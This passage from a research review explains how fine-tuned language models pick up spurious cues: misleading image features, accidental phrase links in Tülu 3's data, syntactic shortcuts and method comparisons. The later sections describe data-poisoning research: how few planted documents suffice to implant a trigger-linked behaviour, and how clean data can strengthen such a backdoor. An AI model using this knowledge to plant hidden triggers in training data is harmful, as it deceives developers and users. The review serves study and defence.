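| Llama 3.2, 11 and 90 billion parameters | 25.3%, 31.5% | 29.9%, 36.7% | 73.2%, 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 and 32 billion parameters | 35.0%, 33.1% | 41.6%, 45.0% | 77.9%, 80.7% |
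| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 18.9%, 17.3% | 24.0%, 47.2% | 75.6%, 82.2% |

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores themselves don't describe current systems.

A warning in the prompt about misleading features raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the original questions from 37.9% to 51.6%. Further training had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained the model on generated pictures for most of the 124 cues, then tested it on original pictures with cues left out of the training. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. When they trained it on ordinary questions instead, its accuracy was 34.4%, so the improvement came from the misleading examples rather than from additional training alone.

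The researchers suggest that the model learned a general skill of ignoring distractions and looking at the whole scene. It may also have learned a new shortcut of avoiding the answer suggested by the most striking cue, since that answer was always wrong in the generated training pictures. On ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right, the model's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Mixing ordinary questions into the training data roughly halved this loss, but the model then scored only 64.8% on unseen misleading cues.

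## Accidental patterns in fine-tuning data

Training on misleading pictures taught a chatbot to ignore cues it had relied on, but fine-tuning can also create new shortcuts. Post-training data for a language model usually combine many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or correcting a user's mistakes. If a phrase or format is common in one dataset and rare in the others, the model can learn to treat it as a signal for that behaviour. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, named this problem after the chunks of data that cause it.

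The main examples come from Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers published the fine-tuning data, some 940,000 prompts. About 250 of these ask when someone invented something they did not, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the training answer corrects the mistake. After training, Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. It had learned to reject questions of that form, whether or not the premise was true. Tülu 3 also linked formal language with code, and sometimes answered formally worded questions with unrequested code. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

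Murray and colleagues found these failures with a search program called SURF. It starts with a description of an unwanted behaviour, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a list of features a prompt can have, such as formal vocabulary. In each round, a language model writes a few hundred prompts, each combining up to five features. The model under test answers them, and another model scores how bad the answers are. SURF is then more likely to pick features from the worst cases in the next round. A companion program, TURF, searches the training data for responses similar to the bad part of an answer and counts the features their prompts share. For the unrequested code, 831 of the 1,000 closest matches had prompts with very formal wording.

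To test whether the data caused the behaviour, the researchers trained models on altered versions of it. The models denied fewer true inventions when the data contained fewer questions about false ones, or more questions about true ones with correct answers. Models trained on each version still rejected over 90% of the false inventions.

Such links can distort test scores. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in a layout that Tülu 3's training data uses for short-answer tasks. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while a Qwen2 model's results hardly changed.

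SURF also found failures in commercial models from 2025. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." It always answered no when asked "Is 2+5=7?" but never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Outsiders can't search Claude's training data, so they can only infer the cause of this failure.

Larger models learned the accidental links too. Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same supervised data. The researchers measured three links, including one between the phrase "Write a Python function" and answers that contain code without any introduction, and found all three in every version. The smallest version followed them most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. One would expect this if the links hold throughout the fine-tuning data, because using them then lowers the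 loss at any model size. In the 8-billion-parameter version, two later stages of training strengthened some links and weakened others but removed none.

### Sentence structure and subject area

A link can also involve grammar rather than particular words. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo 2 models to complete 21,606 statements of facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own fixed sequence of parts of speech. The researchers then tested the models on the same facts, using a sequence that belonged to another subject area.

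| Parameters | Usual structure | Usual structure, key words replaced by antonyms | Structure from another subject area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 40% |

Accuracy fell by 41 to 54 percentage points when structure and subject no longer matched, and the largest model lost the most. Replacing key words with antonyms changed what the sentence meant but made almost no difference to accuracy. But structure alone wasn't enough, since no model got more than 27% right with random words of the correct grammatical type.

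The design probably exaggerates the problem. Shaib and colleagues used neutral wording, like "X has an association with Y", so that the words would not reveal the subject area. A person has associations with a country, an occupation and a native language, so the sentence structure may be the only sign of which one the statement is about, whereas an ordinary question would name it.

They also tested released models on tasks from an existing fine-tuning collection. In judging the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B was 85% accurate with familiar structures and 48% with others, while GPT-4o was 69% and 36% accurate. However, the researchers classed a structure as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. Some drop was therefore likely whatever the cause, because they were comparing prompts a model had already handled well with prompts it had already failed. They also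 can't confirm whether GPT-4o was trained on this collection.

### Measuring which feature a model prefers

If two features always occur together in training, we can find out which one a model has learned by separating them afterwards. In one experiment, researchers trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to label passages X or Y. All the X passages were Spanish code and all the Y passages were English prose. They then tested the two combinations that the model had not seen:

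| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training label X | Test: X if the model uses language, Y if it uses code |
| English | Test: Y if the model uses language, X if it uses code | Training label Y |

The model mostly relied on language. To measure how strongly it relied on one feature over the other, the researchers took the logarithm of the odds in favour of that feature for each test combination and averaged the two. Suppose the model gives Spanish prose the label X with a probability of 95%, and English code the label Y with a probability of 80%. The odds in favour of language are 19 to 1 and 4 to 1, the logarithms are 2.94 and 1.39, and the average is 2.17. A negative score would mean that the model relied more on whether the passage contained code.

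The researchers did the same for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features. They gave each feature a single strength, and the difference between two strengths predicts the score, as chess ratings predict the result of a game. When they estimated the strengths from all pairs but one, they correctly predicted the preferred feature in the remaining pair 92% of the time.

Features that run through a whole passage, such as its language, tended to be strong. Truthfulness was among the weakest. When truth and emotional tone coincided in the training set, the model sorted new passages by tone, even if every sentence was false. Truthfulness was slightly stronger in a model with 27 billion parameters, but still weak. Naming the intended feature in the prompt during fine-tuning usually shifted the model towards it.

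This ranking comes from artificial passages in which two features always coincide. Real data usually contain exceptions, and if there are enough exceptions, a model can learn to rely on even a weak feature.

### Supervised and preference-based training

The fine-tuning method might also affect which links a model learns. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. Preference-based methods such as DPO and KTO also use bad answers, and train the model to favour the good ones. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared the three methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, with a misleading link planted in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. The table gives average accuracy at 10% and at 90%.

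| Task and planted link | Supervised | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: right answers contain certain words | 55.1%, 56.7% | 80.2%, 80.7% | 77.5%, 78.1% |
| Maths: right answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8%, 64.3% | 80.0%, 75.1% | 78.7%, 77.9% |
| Documents: right answers contain a date | 39.9%, 42.3% | 30.4%, 31.7% | 31.1%, 30.2% |
| Documents: the answer is never near the start | 43.9%, 32.0% | 30.2%, 29.0% | 30.5%, 30.1% |
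| Documents: the right response is "no answer" | 46.5%, 10.8% | 30.7%, 20.0% | 30.9%, 28.4% |

The preference-based methods did better in maths, and supervised training did better on most questions about documents. But a method can have low accuracy for reasons unrelated to the planted link, so the change in accuracy between the 10% and 90% settings is a better measure of the link's effect. DPO was the most stable, never losing more than 2.5 points, while supervised training lost 12 and 36 points on the last two tasks. Using a larger model did not prevent such losses. With the "no answer" link, the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 47.2% to 7.0% under supervised training.

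DPO may have been stable only because it changed the models less. Supervised training ran for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO ran for one epoch at 0.000003. A method that barely alters a model will preserve its earlier behaviour, good or bad, and the experiment can't separate this effect from real resistance to misleading correlations.

The number of trainable parameters also matters, but its effect depends on how prominent the cue is. In *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, Mateos Salles (2026) fine-tuned models with LoRA adapters on texts such as film reviews, in which certain words were associated with one category. Larger adapters increased reliance on a single cue word but reduced reliance when there were many cue words. In the smallest model, the gap in accuracy between reviews with and without the cue shrank from 20 points to 7 as the adapter grew. The gap stayed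 below one point in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, but a model that already classifies reviews well has little to gain from a cue. Mateos Salles found that neither using larger models nor training for longer fully prevented reliance on cues.

### Number or share of misleading examples

A fixed number of misleading examples can remain effective as a dataset grows, even though their share of the data shrinks. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a small number of planted documents, which linked a particular phrase to an unusual output. About the same number of planted documents was enough to teach the link at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

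The larger models in this experiment were mostly trained on larger datasets, so a greater ability to learn from rare examples could have offset the dilution of the planted ones. But the researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, with similar results. Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. In the 2025 study *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, which covered 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models were more susceptible to harmful fine-tuning data. In the experiments of *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, however, the effect depended on the share of planted examples, so their number isn't always decisive.

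Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even strengthen a planted link. In one experiment, a Qwen model trained on planted examples alone used the associated style in only 8% of its answers to prompts with the cue. When the researchers added 20,000 clean examples of the same task without the cue, the figure rose to 72%, while the style stayed rare in answers to other prompts. In a related experiment, training for just as long on the planted examples alone had no effect, so the extra training steps don't explain the result.

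The same thing happened in a small classifier of handwritten digits, trained on data that paired a mark in the corner with a wrong label. The researchers tested the mark on kinds of digit that had never carried it in training. At first, it caused the wrong answer in 9.8% of cases. The rate rose to 60.5% when they added unmarked, correctly labelled examples of the digits that had carried the mark. When they added the same number of examples of other digits instead, the rate fell to 6.2%.

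Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the planted examples, the task and the cue always occur together, so the behaviour could belong to either. Training tends to attribute it to the task, which makes up most of the input, and the behaviour then doesn't appear in conversations about other things. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the cue as the explanation. In the regression model, the share of the planted behaviour that appears when the cue occurs in an ordinary conversation is

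L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of planted examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the planted one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the cue, respectively. The paper's illustrative values are a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these values and 5,000 planted examples, L is 3% without clean data, 63% with 5,000 closely matched clean examples and 76% with 100,000. With only 100 planted examples, L cannot exceed about 6%, however much clean data is added.

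According to the formula, the effect requires a minimum number of planted examples and, in a dataset of fixed size, is strongest when they make up an intermediate share of the data. The formula doesn't explain why a large enough number of planted examples sometimes taught the model the link without any clean data.

### Why dilution has different effects

The content of added data matters more than the amount. Questions about true inventions weakened Tülu 3's habit of denying them because they paired the cue with a different response. The clean examples in Clarke and colleagues' experiments lacked the cue, so they ruled out the rival explanation but didn't contradict the link between the cue and the response. Most web text does neither for a rare phrase, which may be why adding more of it made so little difference to Souly and colleagues' models.

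By contrast, Wei and colleagues found that memorisation of a passage weakens when other text dilutes it. This is probably because a model must retain a long sequence of particular words to recite a passage, and nothing else in the data reinforces most of them. A planted link is a single association, and every planted document strengthens it, even if the rest of the wording differs. The link takes up less capacity and should survive longer gaps between exposures.

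Models can still forget planted links. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the links. Clarke and colleagues also found that extra clean data reduced the effect once planted examples were so rare that the average training batch contained fewer than one. Clean data can therefore strengthen a link by providing contrast and weaken it by spacing out the planted examples. The mix of clean and planted data determines which effect is larger.

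Checking fine-tuning datasets one at a time is therefore risky. A model can learn an accidental link from a dataset that has no visible effect by itself once developers mix it with others, just as filtering web pictures one by one can leave the link between pickups and the countryside in place. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising the templates and tags that reveal an example's source before combining datasets, but they have not tested this. Their method would probably not have caught "elucidate", an ordinary word that happened to be common in one coding dataset.
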